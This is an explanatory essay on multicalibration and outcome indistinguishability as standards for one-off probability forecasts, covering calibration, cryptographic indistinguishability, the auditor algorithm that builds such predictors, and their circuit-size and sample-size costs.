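# Outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration: predictors that are correct relative to a class of tests

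## What can it mean for the probability of a one-off event to be correct?

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are two standards for judging probability forecasts of events that happen only once, such as whether a patient will be alive in five years or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Computer scientists introduced them between 2017 and 2021 because they were concerned about algorithms that score people for credit, medical treatment or parole. Each person has only one outcome, so nobody can check that person's probability directly. Both standards count a set of forecasts as good if no test in a stated class can detect a mismatch between the forecasts and the outcomes.

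Statisticians call the probability of an outcome for a single person an individual probability, or individual risk, and have never agreed on what it refers to. In *On Individual Risk*, Philip Dawid (2014) examined nine interpretations of probability, from equally likely cards in a casino to one person's betting odds, and found fault with every one. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, still considers the question open and finds that remarkable given how many decisions depend on these probabilities.

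### Why counting similar cases stops working

The natural reading of "a 70% chance of surviving five years" is that about 70% of past patients of the same age with the same kind of tumour were alive five years later. This reading works as long as the patient's record is short enough that many people share it.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Outcome Indistinguishability* why a probability can't always be read as the rate of an outcome among people of the same type. Modern predictors take in such detailed data, like a patient's genome-wide risk factors or a borrower's online transactions and browsing data, that every person has a unique record. Each type then has one member, so the five-year survival rate within a patient's type is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which until the five years are up.

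One could discard some of the detail again, but then someone has to choose which. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, imagine an insurer who wants the probability that a woman called Alice will die within a year. The insurer could group her with people of her age, sex and blood pressure, and could also add her weight, job, marital status or vaccination history. Each grouping generally gives a different death rate, and nothing in the data makes one of them the correct one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It also arises in practice, and Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, notes that valid medical risk models can give the same patient very different risks.

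Dawid saw little evidence that the rate would settle at a "deep" risk if the insurer kept adding detail. He also pointed out that such evidence would be hard to collect, since the group of people who match on every detail shrinks until only the one person remains.

A different approach assumes that some unknown process, called Nature, assigns each individual case a true probability p* and draws the outcome with that probability. If p* is always exactly 0 or 1, the world is deterministic and only looks random to people who lack the information or computing power to predict it. This assumption gives individual probabilities a clear mathematical meaning but does not make them observable. Roth and colleagues compare two worlds. In one, every day has a 1/2 chance of rain. In the other, God picked half of all days at random before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and stay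 dry on the rest. No amount of rainfall data can distinguish the two worlds, yet a forecaster who announces 50% every day is exactly right in the first and wrong by 50 percentage points every day in the second.

So "close to p*" is no use as a working standard of correctness, whatever one thinks of p* itself. (Dawid thinks that objective individual risks do not exist. The computer scientists mostly keep p* as a convenient abstraction and make no assumption about its values.)

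### Calibration, and how little it asks

A predictor is a function p that takes the record of a case and returns a number from 0 to 1, read as the probability that the outcome is 1, meaning that the event happens (for example, the patient survives). Dawid proposed comparing these numbers with outcomes, without reference to "true probabilities". The basic comparison is calibration, which says that a fraction v of the cases with score v should have outcome 1. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and likewise for every other score.

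Dawid also argued that forecasters should at least be calibrated. A forecaster's own probabilities imply that she is certain to be calibrated in the long run. If she isn't, something she was sure would happen has not happened, and that discredits the whole set of forecasts.

Höltgen describes calibration as useful for predicting how many events will occur without predicting which ones. A lender with a thousand identical loans can add up calibrated scores to predict how many borrowers will repay, which is enough to set an interest rate. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew p* should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone with only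 a calibrated forecast should apply the same rule to the forecast, even if it is far from p*, because no other way of using that forecast does better on average.

The trouble is that calibration is far too easy to achieve. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 300 will survive:

- Predictor A gives everyone 30%. Of the 1,000 patients with that score, 300 survive.
- Predictor B gives 100% to the 300 who will survive and 0% to the other 700.

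Both predictors are perfectly calibrated, but Predictor A is nearly useless because it doesn't help a doctor choose between two patients. Such a predictor can also do harm. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a mortgage lender that gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying. The scores are calibrated for that community, but the lender turns down the members who would have repaid along with everyone else in it.

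A forecaster can be calibrated overall but not on parts of the population, so the remedy is to check calibration on those parts too. In Dawid's example, it rains every other day and the forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain. She is calibrated over all days, but not over the odd-numbered days, when it either always rains or never does. Multicalibration requires calibration on every group in a large, specified collection of groups, which may overlap.

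Calibration can't be required for every group, because some groups have only one member, and calibration on those means predicting everyone's outcome perfectly, which nobody can learn to do from a limited sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who, once the outcomes are known, finds a set of people who did better than their scores predicted. Either the learning algorithm overlooked something about these people, or they were lucky. With hindsight one can always assemble a lucky group, so finding one doesn't show that the algorithm overlooked anything. Their answer is to require calibration on exactly those groups that somebody could have picked out efficiently from the records before seeing the outcomes. The quality of a prediction then depends on a notion of feasible computation, which cryptography already had.

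### When two sources count as the same

A cryptographer can hide a message by adding a random string to it, with the string as the key. This is perfectly secure, but the key has to be as long as the message. Stretching a short random key into a long string by a fixed recipe would be far more convenient. The long string cannot be truly random, because a 100-bit key can produce at most 2^100 different strings, however long they are. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could try every key, but one with an ordinary amount of time cannot, and may be unable to tell that the string isn't random.

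Cryptographers turned this into a definition. In the loose version that Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, gives, two probability distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can "tell them apart". In the precise version, an algorithm D receives a sample from one of two sources, X or Y, and outputs 0 or 1. What matters is the gap

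|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]|,

which goes by the name of D's advantage. If the advantage is negligible for every efficient D, the two sources count as the same for all practical purposes. An output of 1 has no meaning in itself. Only a difference in how often it appears would give the sources away.

An algorithm is called efficient here, or said to run in polynomial time, if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. On an input of 100 bits, an algorithm that takes the square of the length needs 10,000 steps, while one that tries all 2^100 possibilities needs about 10^30. This convention is generous, since it also counts algorithms that need the hundredth power of the length, which no one could run in practice.

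To put a number on "efficient", people use circuit size. A circuit is a network of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT) that turns input bits into an output bit, and its size is the number of gates. According to the 2012 lecture notes for *CSCI 5440*, a cryptography course at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, a program that runs for t steps and uses s bits of memory corresponds to a circuit of roughly t times s gates. A limit on circuit size therefore limits how much time and memory someone can use.

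On this view, randomness depends on the observer. Goldreich's *Pseudorandom Generators* (2008) illustrates this with a coin toss whose result Bob has to guess. If he guesses before Alice flips the coin, he is right half the time. If he guesses while the coin is in the air, he is still right half the time, although the motion has already fixed the result in principle. If he has instruments that measure the motion exactly, but no time to process the readings, he does no better. If the instruments are connected to a powerful computer that solves the equations of motion, he may do much better. In the last two cases the coin and Bob's information are the same, and only his computing power differs.

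The definition covers a whole class of algorithms because passing a few tests means little. People used the random-number generator RC4 in practice, yet according to the Hong Kong notes, a trivial test that looks at one small piece of its output distinguishes it from random with an advantage of 1/256.

### Judging a predictor by its simulated outcomes

Outcome indistinguishability applies this definition to predictions. For each person's record, we can simulate an outcome by tossing a coin weighted by the predictor's score for that person. We then have two sources of data, one with real outcomes and one with simulated outcomes. A predictor is outcome-indistinguishable for a class of tests if no test in the class can tell the two sources apart with an advantage above some small tolerance. Dwork and colleagues picture a medical board that receives patient files whose five-year outcomes are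 either real or simulated, and the board should not be able to tell which.

The constant predictor, which gives every patient a 30% chance of survival, can fail a test of this kind. Suppose that half of the 1,000 patients above have a small tumour, and that 250 of these 500 survive, compared with 50 of the other 500. Let the test output 1 when the record shows a small tumour and the outcome is survival. This happens for 25% of real files drawn at random, but only 15% of the time when the outcomes come from the constant predictor (half the patients, times 30%). The test therefore has an advantage of 10 percentage points, and the predictor fails. A predictor that gives 50% to patients with small tumours and 10% to the rest would match the real data on this test, though it might still fail another test, such as one that looks at a gene.

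Ordinary calibration fits the same scheme. Gopalan and Hu show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pair (score, real outcome) has the same distribution as the pair (score, simulated outcome). Besides the outcome, a calibration test uses only a person's score, which is why the constant predictor passes.

A predictor can be correct in the sense of passing every efficient test and still be wrong about every person. Dwork and colleagues consider a Nature that assigns 1 to half of all people and 0 to the others, in such a way that no efficient algorithm can guess who is who noticeably better than chance. The predictor that gives everyone 1/2 then passes every efficient test, although it is off by 1/2 for each person. They acknowledge that one can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection will find. Cryptographers replace true randomness with a simple deterministic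 recipe, whereas here a simple random model stands in for a Nature that may be deterministic and very complicated. One argument for this weaker standard is that the stronger one requires a comparison with p*, which nobody can make.

A second limit, unrelated to computing power, is that a test can use only the information in the record. A genome identifies almost everybody uniquely, as Dwork and colleagues remark, but it does not determine whether they will repay a loan. If the record lacks the relevant fact, even a test with unlimited computing power will miss the error, and adding one question to the application form could reveal errors in a predictor that had passed every test.

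Dawid published his account of calibration in 1982, the same year that Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, laid the foundations of computational indistinguishability. By the early 2000s forecasting theorists were asking for calibration on many sets of days at once, such as odd days, prime-numbered days and days after a long wet spell. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum defined multicalibration in a 2017 preprint, published in 2018, to protect against discrimination by algorithms. In 2020 Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, with Cynthia Dwork and Gal Yona, defined outcome indistinguishability and showed that one version of it is nearly equivalent to multicalibration. Their work appeared at a conference in 2021.

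Every guarantee of this kind is limited to the class of tests that somebody chose. Suppose a lender certifies its predictor against all circuits of up to a million gates. A loan broker with a much larger computer searches for applicants whom the predictor overrates and sends them to the lender. The certificate does not cover this search, because it concerns the average behaviour of small tests on ordinary applicants, while the broker runs a large computation, chooses which applicants the lender sees and profits from each mistake. Anyone who uses a predictor to evaluate the work of a stronger optimizer has the same problem. The lender can use more resources to enlarge the class of tests, but the broker can also buy a larger computer. The main question about these guarantees is whether enlarging the class can ever give lasting protection against such a broker. The answer depends on how the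 class enters the definitions and what resources are needed to extend it.

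## How are multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability defined, and why do they nearly coincide?

Multicalibration is a condition on groups of cases, and outcome indistinguishability (OI) is a condition on tests. The two are almost interchangeable because each group corresponds to a test of about the same circuit size, and each test corresponds to a pair of groups. Translating between them mainly changes the tolerances.

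Suppose half of all patients attend clinic A, where 20% have outcome 1, and the other half attend clinic B, where 40% do. A predictor that gives every patient a score of 0.3 is calibrated on the whole population, because 30% of all patients have outcome 1, but its score is 0.1 too high at clinic A and 0.1 too low at clinic B.

### The definitions

Let x be the record of a random case from the population, y its real outcome (0 or 1), p(x) its score, and ỹ an outcome simulated from that score. A group S is a set of records, and C is the stated collection of groups. Pr means probability and E means average. A vertical bar restricts either one to the cases that meet the condition after it.

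A predictor is multiaccurate on C with tolerance α if every group S in C satisfies

|Pr[y = 1 | x ∈ S] − E[p(x) | x ∈ S]| ≤ α.

Multiaccuracy compares the real rate in each group with the group's average score. At clinic A the real rate is 0.2 and the average score is 0.3, so the constant predictor is multiaccurate on the two clinics only if the tolerance is at least 0.1. Checking this doesn't require knowing Nature's probabilities p*, because the average of p* over a group equals the group's real rate.

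Being right on average is a weak requirement. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) give an example in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*. Two kinds of people are equally common, and everyone has outcome 1 with probability 1/2. A predictor that gives 0 to one kind and 1 to the other has the right average over the whole population, although each score is off by 1/2.

Multicalibration rules this out by looking at each score separately. A predictor is multicalibrated on C with tolerance α if, for every group S in C and every score v that enough members of S have,

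|Pr[y = 1 | x ∈ S and p(x) = v] − v| ≤ α.

(How many members count as "enough" matters, and comes up below.)

A predictor satisfies OI for a class of tests with tolerance ε if every test T in the class satisfies

|Pr[T(x, y) = 1] − Pr[T(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the advantage of T. In this version, which Dwork and colleagues call no-access OI, the predictor affects the test's input only through the outcome. In sample-access OI the test also receives the score of the sampled case, so the comparison is between T(x, y, p(x)) and T(x, ỹ, p(x)), which differ only in the outcome. Sample-access OI is at least as demanding, because a test can ignore the score. There are two stricter levels, one where the test may query the predictor on other cases and one where it receives the predictor's code.

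In the clinic example, one test outputs 1 exactly when the patient is from clinic A and the outcome is 1. It does so with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 on real outcomes and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on simulated outcomes. Its advantage is 0.05, so the constant predictor fails OI for any class that contains this test and any tolerance below 0.05.

Goldreich, in his comments on the OI paper by Dwork and colleagues, defines the notion without mentioning individuals or risk. He starts from two joint distributions, (X, Y) and (X, Y′), with the same first element, and calls them outcome indistinguishable if every test in the class outputs 1 about equally often on both. Here X is the record, Y the real outcome and Y′ the simulated one. No-access OI is then ordinary computational indistinguishability, restricted to pairs that share their first element. The higher access levels add something new, because the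 test may also learn the probabilities behind Y′, though never those behind Y.

A real medical board would look at many files at once. Suppose a test is given 100 files, either all with real outcomes or all with simulated ones, and distinguishes the two with an advantage of 0.05. If we replace the real outcomes with simulated ones one file at a time, the probability that the test outputs 1 changes by 0.05 over 100 steps, so at least one step changes it by 0.0005 or more. Filling in the other 99 files beforehand turns that step into a test of a single file. Dwork and colleagues use this argument to show that a tolerance of ε/m for tests of one file gives a tolerance of ε for tests of m files, as long as the class includes tests with the other files already filled in.

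### From groups to tests and back

The clinic test above comes from a general recipe. For any group S, let T_S be the test that outputs 1 when the case belongs to S and the outcome is 1. On real outcomes this happens with probability Pr[x ∈ S] times the group's real rate, and on simulated outcomes with probability Pr[x ∈ S] times its average score. Therefore

advantage of T_S = Pr[x ∈ S] × (error of the average score on S).

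Dividing the advantage of 0.05 by clinic A's share of the population, one half, gives the error of 0.1. If the smallest group in C makes up a share γ of the population, then OI with tolerance αγ for all tests T_S implies multiaccuracy on C with tolerance α.

The other direction is less obvious, because a test's output need not mean anything. But an outcome has just two possible values, so a test T defines two groups. Let S₁ contain the records on which T outputs 1 if the outcome is 1, and let S₀ contain the records on which T outputs 1 if the outcome is 0. The advantage of T can't be larger than

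Pr[x ∈ S₁] × (error on S₁) + Pr[x ∈ S₀] × (error on S₀).

So if the average score is right to within ε/2 on both groups, the advantage is at most ε.

A test that outputs 1 for patients from clinic A with outcome 1 and for patients from clinic B with outcome 0 has clinic A as S₁ and clinic B as S₀. It outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40 on real outcomes and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50 on simulated ones. Its advantage is 0.10, and each clinic contributes 0.05. The contributions from S₁ and S₀ can also cancel. For example, a test that outputs 1 for every patient from clinic A, whatever the outcome, has clinic A as both S₁ and S₀, so its advantage is zero.

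A test can thus have an advantage only if the average score is wrong on a group that the test defines. This turns any class of tests into a list of accuracy checks, and p* satisfies each one exactly.

The translation also preserves complexity, which makes it useful. Deciding whether a record belongs to S₁ takes one run of T on the record with the outcome set to 1, and running T_S takes a membership check for S plus a single AND gate. A lender who certifies a predictor against all tests of up to a million gates has therefore certified its averages on all the groups that circuits of up to a million gates can recognise, and vice versa. Switching from one notion to the other gives the lender no extra protection against a broker with a bigger computer.

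### Cutting the groups by score

The constant predictor has only one score, so at each clinic multiaccuracy and multicalibration ask the same thing of it. The difference shows up with a predictor that uses two scores, 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose that there are 200 patients, 100 at each clinic, with these results:

| | Score 0.1 | Score 0.5 | Average score | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 75 patients, 0 with outcome 1 | 25 patients, 20 with outcome 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
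| Clinic B | 25 patients, 10 with outcome 1 | 75 patients, 30 with outcome 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both clinics | 100 patients, 10 with outcome 1 | 100 patients, 50 with outcome 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

This predictor is exactly right on average at each clinic and perfectly calibrated on the whole population. Yet 80% of clinic A patients with a score of 0.5 have outcome 1, as do 40% of clinic B patients with a score of 0.1.

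A test that uses only the clinic and the outcome has no advantage here, but one that also uses the score can. Suppose the test outputs 1 for patients from clinic A with a score of 0.5 and outcome 1. It outputs 1 for 20 of the 200 patients, a probability of 0.10, but for only 12.5 on average in the simulation, a probability of 0.0625, so its advantage is 0.0375. Patients from clinic A with a score of 0.5 make up one eighth of the population, and dividing 0.0375 by 1/8 gives 0.3, the gap between their actual outcome rate of 80% and the predicted 50%.

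The members of S with score v form a group, so multicalibration on C is multiaccuracy on all the groups obtained by cutting each S in C into slices with equal scores, as Dwork and colleagues observe. The only difference is that these slices depend on the predictor, so a test needs the score to recognise them, and sample access supplies it. The translation then works as before. Each group S and score v give a test that accepts when the individual is in S, the score is v and the outcome is 1. Each test T gives the groups {x : T(x, b, v) = 1}, one for each outcome b and score v.

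Dwork and colleagues first round the scores to m possible values. To get multicalibration with tolerance α, they then need OI with tolerance α²γ/m, where γ is again the smallest group's share of the population. With ten possible scores, groups that each make up half the population and α = 0.1, that comes to 0.0005, compared with 0.05 for multiaccuracy. The tolerance must be this small because a slice just large enough to count may hold only αγ/m of the population. In the other direction, multicalibration with tolerance ε/4 on the groups that the tests define gives OI with tolerance ε. So the two notions coincide up to a change of tolerance, which is small in this direction but can be large in the first.

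A later formulation by Dwork and colleagues defines both multiaccuracy and multicalibration as forms of indistinguishability. A predictor is multiaccurate if, for each group S, the pair (membership in S, outcome) has nearly the same distribution for real and simulated outcomes. It is multicalibrated if this holds for the triple (membership in S, outcome, score). "Nearly the same" means that a test that sees only the pair or the triple has little advantage in telling real outcomes from simulated ones, even with unlimited computing power. Computing power is therefore limited only through the choice of groups.

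### Why the approximate versions are delicate

These choices would not matter if the definitions required exact equality. But no one can learn an exactly multicalibrated predictor from a finite sample, so a definition has to specify which errors it allows.

Calibration can reasonably ignore rarely used scores, because three patients with a score of 0.37 are too few to give a good estimate of the rate among such patients. In the definition that Dwork and colleagues use, a score v counts for a group S only if the share of members with that score is at least α, the tolerance, divided by the number of different scores in S. With a tolerance of 0.05 and ten scores, the definition ignores any score that fewer than 0.5% of the group have, and so at most 5% of the group in total. The threshold falls as the number of scores grows, so a predictor with finer scores has to be accurate on smaller parts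 of the group.

An easier rule would multiply each error by the slice's share of the population, so that errors on small slices count for less. Algorithms handle this version better, but Dwork and colleagues point out that it can guarantee almost nothing. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and a predictor gives each person one of 100 scores at random. Each slice holds at most about 1% of the people, so even the largest possible error counts for only about 0.01, and the random scores satisfy the rule.

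Dwork and colleagues describe a related loophole. In their example, a predictor has many different scores, and each score has a group consisting of exactly the people with that score and outcome 1. The scores are badly wrong on these groups, but each group is so small that its error hardly counts, so the predictor is multicalibrated by their definition. It is not strictly multicalibrated, which would require it to be right on all the groups at once for most scores. Rounding the scores to a grid of k values makes a multicalibrated predictor with tolerance ε strictly multicalibrated, with a tolerance of kε plus the rounding error.

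Nearly equal scores cause another problem. If the constant predictor is changed to give 0.2999 at clinic A and 0.3001 at clinic B, its predictions are practically the same, but it goes from perfectly calibrated to off by 0.0999 at both scores. The expected calibration error, a common measure, is the average gap between each score and the real rate among cases with that score, so it jumps from 0 to 0.0999. Rounding the scores to tenths fixes this case. Another fix is to allow only tests whose output probability changes gradually with the score. Gopalan and Hu list four properties that a good measure of approximate calibration should have, including robustness to such tiny changes, and report that no known measure has all four.

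### Between multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, put the whole range into one formula. They require

|E[c(x) · w(p(x)) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ α

for every c and w in stated collections, where c(x) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and w gives each score a weight. If w is always 1, this is multiaccuracy. If w is 1 on a narrow interval of scores and 0 elsewhere, it is multicalibration. (The formula forgives errors on small slices, as in the easier rule above.) Simple weights in between already achieve something. With the weight w(v) = v added, the average of the squared scores on a group can't noticeably exceed the average of the squared true probabilities, which excludes overconfident scores. The predictor that gives 0 or 1 to people whose true probability is 1/2 fails, because its squared scores average 1/2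 and the squared true probabilities 1/4.

The two-score predictor in the table is calibrated on the whole population and multiaccurate on the groups, but not calibrated within them. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) introduced this combination as calibrated multiaccuracy. Some of its tests use the group and the outcome, others use the score and the outcome, and none uses all three.

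One natural class of tests never needs the record, the score and the outcome all at once. Suppose someone takes an action and suffers a loss that depends on the action and the outcome. A test can compare the loss from a fixed rule, which chooses the action from the record, with the loss from the action that would be best if the score were the true probability. OI for these tests is called loss OI. The difference between the two losses splits into a part that depends only on the rule and the outcome, and a part that depends only on the score and the outcome. A form of multiaccuracy is enough for the first part, and a form of calibration is enough for the second.

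Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, proved the converse, that loss OI requires both. Their argument uses an action whose loss is the same for either outcome. With squared error, for example, answering 1/2 always gives a loss of 1/4. If the fixed rule always takes this action, its loss is the same for real and simulated outcomes, so any advantage must come from the score. Loss OI therefore implies the calibration part, and subtracting this part leaves the multiaccuracy part for every other rule.

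Calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires both calibration and multiaccuracy, guarantees much more than either does alone. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a perfectly multiaccurate predictor for which exactly half of the cases with any given score have outcome 1, even though one of the functions on which it is multiaccurate guesses the outcome correctly 75% of the time. If a multiaccurate predictor is also calibrated, guessing 1 whenever its score is above 1/2 does at least as well as the best function in the class. In this example, calibration alone would allow a score of 1/2 for everyone, but multiaccuracy rules that out because the scores must reflect the correlation between the outcomes and the function that guesses well. Calibrated multiaccuracy is also about as hard to achieve as multiaccuracy, and easier than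 multicalibration.

### Outcomes with more than two values

A hospital may want to predict which of ten diagnoses a patient will get, or how many days the patient will stay. Goldreich's formulation covers both cases unchanged, since Y can be a string of bits instead of a single bit. But the predictions get longer, because describing the distribution of a 10-bit outcome takes 1,023 numbers, compared with one for a yes-or-no outcome.

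Multicalibration is harder to achieve when the outcome can take more values, because there are many more possible predictions. If probabilities come in steps of a tenth, there are 11 possible predictions for a yes-or-no outcome and 92,378 for an outcome with ten values. In Gopalan and colleagues' analysis, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes for multicalibration, but only polynomially for their low-degree versions of it.

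The definition of OI itself also needs more care. A single probability says everything about a yes-or-no outcome, so there is only one way to simulate it. That is no longer true when the prediction is "five days on average". Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bernoulli*, work out four definitions, depending on how much the predictor specifies:

- In generative OI the predictor gives a complete distribution for each person, and the test may inspect it. This is the most demanding version and can be expensive.
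- Parametric OI assumes a family of distributions, such as bell curves, and the predictor supplies only the mean and variance. If the real outcomes don't follow a bell curve, some test may always have an advantage, and then no predictor will do.
- In existential OI the predictor gives some statistics, such as the mean and variance, and there must be at least one complete model with those statistics that no test in the class can tell from Nature.
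- Oblivious OI is weaker and restricts the tests: how often a test outputs 1 may depend on the outcome's distribution only through the statistics in question.

The equivalence with multicalibration holds only for oblivious OI, and only for some statistics. The average of the statistic over individuals has to equal the statistic of the pooled outcomes. The mean has this property, but the variance doesn't. Suppose half of all patients are certain to stay 2 days and the other half are certain to stay 8. Each patient's own variance is 0, while the pooled variance is 9. A hospital that sees one stay per patient can estimate the pooled variance but can't directly check the individual variances.

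Jung and colleagues fix this by also grouping patients by their predicted mean. Once the predictor has to predict 2 days for some patients and 8 for others, the variance within each group really is 0, and the data can confirm it. Dwork and colleagues show that some such step is necessary. If the tests aren't given the predicted mean, a predictor can predict a variance of 0 for everyone and still satisfy even existential OI, because a limited test that gets only one outcome per person can't refute the possibility that every outcome was fixed in advance.

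## How is such a predictor built, what does it cost, and how does it do on real data?

The usual way to build an outcome-indistinguishable predictor is to start with a poor one and keep correcting it. A procedure called an auditor searches the class of tests for one that the current predictor fails. The algorithm shifts the scores in the direction that test indicates, and the auditor searches again. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues worked out this method for multicalibration, and Dwork and colleagues extended it to tests in general.

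### The algorithm, and why it stops

A test T can tell real outcomes from simulated ones only on records where its output depends on the outcome. So let

d(x) = T(x, 1) − T(x, 0).

This is 1 where T outputs 1 only for outcome 1, −1 where it outputs 1 only for outcome 0, and 0 where the outcome makes no difference. The probability that T outputs 1 on real outcomes, minus the same probability on simulated outcomes, is then

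a = E[d(x) · (y − p(x))],

and the advantage of T is the size of a without its sign. Anyone with enough past cases and their outcomes can estimate a. For a tolerance ε, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with any predictor p, such as one that gives everybody the same score.
2. Search the class for a test with an advantage above ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Add a · d(x) to the score of every case x, replace scores below 0 with 0 and scores above 1 with 1, and go back to step 2.

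If the algorithm stops, the predictor satisfies OI by definition, so all that needs proof is that it does stop.

In the two-clinic example, the real rates are 0.2 at clinic A and 0.4 at clinic B, everyone gets a score of 0.3, and the tolerance is 0.04. The test that outputs 1 for clinic A patients with outcome 1 has a = −0.05, which exceeds the tolerance in size, so the algorithm lowers clinic A's scores from 0.30 to 0.25 and leaves clinic B's alone. If every patient's true probability equals the clinic's rate, this step reduces the mean squared distance between p and p* from 0.01 to 0.00625, the average of 0.0025 at clinic A and 0.01 at clinic B.

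The matching test for clinic B then raises that clinic's scores to 0.35, which leaves each of the two tests with an advantage of only 0.025. If the class contains no other tests, the algorithm stops with both clinics' scores still off by 0.05. If the class also contains the test that outputs 1 for clinic A patients with outcome 1 and clinic B patients with outcome 0, that test has an advantage of 0.05, and a third step brings the scores to 0.20 for clinic A and 0.40 for clinic B.

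The general proof follows the same squared distance. For a single case, the step changes it to

(p* − p − a·d)² = (p* − p)² − 2a·d·(p* − p) + a²·d².

Over all cases, the average of d·(p* − p) is a, because outcomes average out to p*, and the average of d² is at most 1. The mean squared distance from p* therefore falls at each step by at least 2a² − a² = a², which is more than ε². Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 never moves them farther from p*. The distance is at most 1 at the start and can't go below 0, so the algorithm stops after at most 1/ε² steps.

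The proof measures progress by the squared distance to p*, but the algorithm doesn't need to know p*. Nature's complexity doesn't matter either. If every value of p* in the clinic example were 0 or 1, the squared distance would start much higher and stay high, but the first step would still lower it by 0.00375.

The argument also applies when groups overlap. Raising women's scores may spoil calibration for people over 60, and fixing that may spoil it for women again. The auditor may have to correct the same group many times, but the scores can't return to an earlier state, because each correction brings them closer to p* on average.

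The same proof covers sample-access tests, which also take the score as input, because each step treats the current scores as given. For multicalibration, counting the corrections directly gives a smaller bound. Suppose the scores come in steps of α, and the smallest group makes up a share γ of the population. The smallest slice that counts then holds a share α²γ of the population. Moving a slice that is off by α to its real rate lowers the mean squared distance by at least α² · α²γ, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(α⁴γ) corrections. For α = 0.1 and groups of at least half the population, that is 20,000. Using the equivalent OI tolerance of 0.0005 would give a bound of four million.

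### How large the predictor gets

The finished predictor applies every correction to each new case. Each correction takes two runs of a test, one for each possible outcome, plus a multiplication and an addition. For tests of size s, the resulting circuit has size O(s/ε²), the bound Dwork and colleagues state for the no-access and sample-access levels. (Tests that may query the predictor on other cases require a different and much larger construction.) The corresponding bound for multicalibration is O(s/(α⁴γ)).

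A lender who wants to pass all tests of up to a million gates with a tolerance of 0.01 may need 10,000 corrections of about two million gates each, or 20 billion gates in total. Doubling the size of the tests doubles this total, and halving the tolerance quadruples it. The total doesn't depend on how borrowers behave, even though p* itself may have no small circuit. Complexity theorists use the same kind of counting argument in regularity lemmas. But a predictor with 20 billion gates is far larger than any of the tests it passes.

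### Finding a failed test is a learning problem

The hard part of the algorithm is step 2, where the auditor looks for a failed test. If there are only twenty groups, the auditor can check them all. But one can define 3³⁰ groups, about 200 trillion, by fixing some of 30 yes-or-no attributes, and there are far more million-gate circuits than that. For classes this large, the auditor has to find a failed test without trying each one.

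Every past case has a residual y − p(x), which is positive if the outcome was 1 and negative if it was 0. The auditor needs a function d from the class that tends to be positive where the residuals are positive and negative where they are negative. This is much like fitting a classifier to labelled data, and learning theorists call the exact task weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means that the learner can't assume that any function in the class fits the data well. "Weak" means that it only has to find a function that does somewhat better than chance whenever the class contains one that does clearly better. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration and this task are about equally hard, since an efficient weak agnostic learner for a class of groups gives an efficient way to multicalibrate on them, and vice versa.

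For rich classes of tests, building such a predictor is intractable if ordinary cryptography is secure. Suppose Nature computes each outcome with a pseudorandom function, a small circuit with a secret key whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The predictor that gives everyone 1/2 then fails a small test that has the key built in and outputs 1 when the outcome matches the function. The test outputs 1 every time on real outcomes and half the time on simulated ones, so its advantage is 1/2, but the auditor can't find it efficiently without breaking the pseudorandom function. By the size bound, a reasonably small predictor passes every test in the class, but no efficient algorithm can produce it.

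A lender can certify its predictor only against the class of tests its auditor can search. If the auditor fits decision trees of depth five and the fitting routine is good at finding the best ones, a clean audit is evidence that the predictor passes tests of that kind, but not that it passes tests computed by circuits with a million gates.

### How many cases it takes

The auditor works from a finite sample, so a predictor can appear to fail a test by chance. An average estimated from n cases is typically off by about 1/√n, and estimating all N tests to within ε at once takes about log N/ε² cases. Once the algorithm has used a sample to choose a correction, the same cases no longer give a fair check on the corrected predictor. The simplest remedy is to use new cases in each of the 1/ε² rounds, for a total of about log N/ε⁴. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reused their sample with techniques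 from differential privacy, which limit how much the algorithm's choices can depend on any single case.

In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) improve on the log N/ε⁴ rate for OI, which they attribute to Dwork and colleagues. For tests that see only the case and the outcome, and with no assumptions about Nature, they replace log N with the fat-shattering dimension of the class. This is roughly the largest number of cases on which its functions can be clearly high or low in every combination. The dimension can be finite even for infinite classes, and a matching lower bound shows that the number of cases needed must grow with it.

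Suppose a learner knows the distribution of cases and has a list of candidate predictors that includes p*. The amount of data it needs then doesn't depend only on how rich the class of tests is. For example, if the learner already knows that the outcome never happens in one half of the population, tests confined to that half require no data, but an equally rich class of tests confined to the other half may require enough data to learn p* there.

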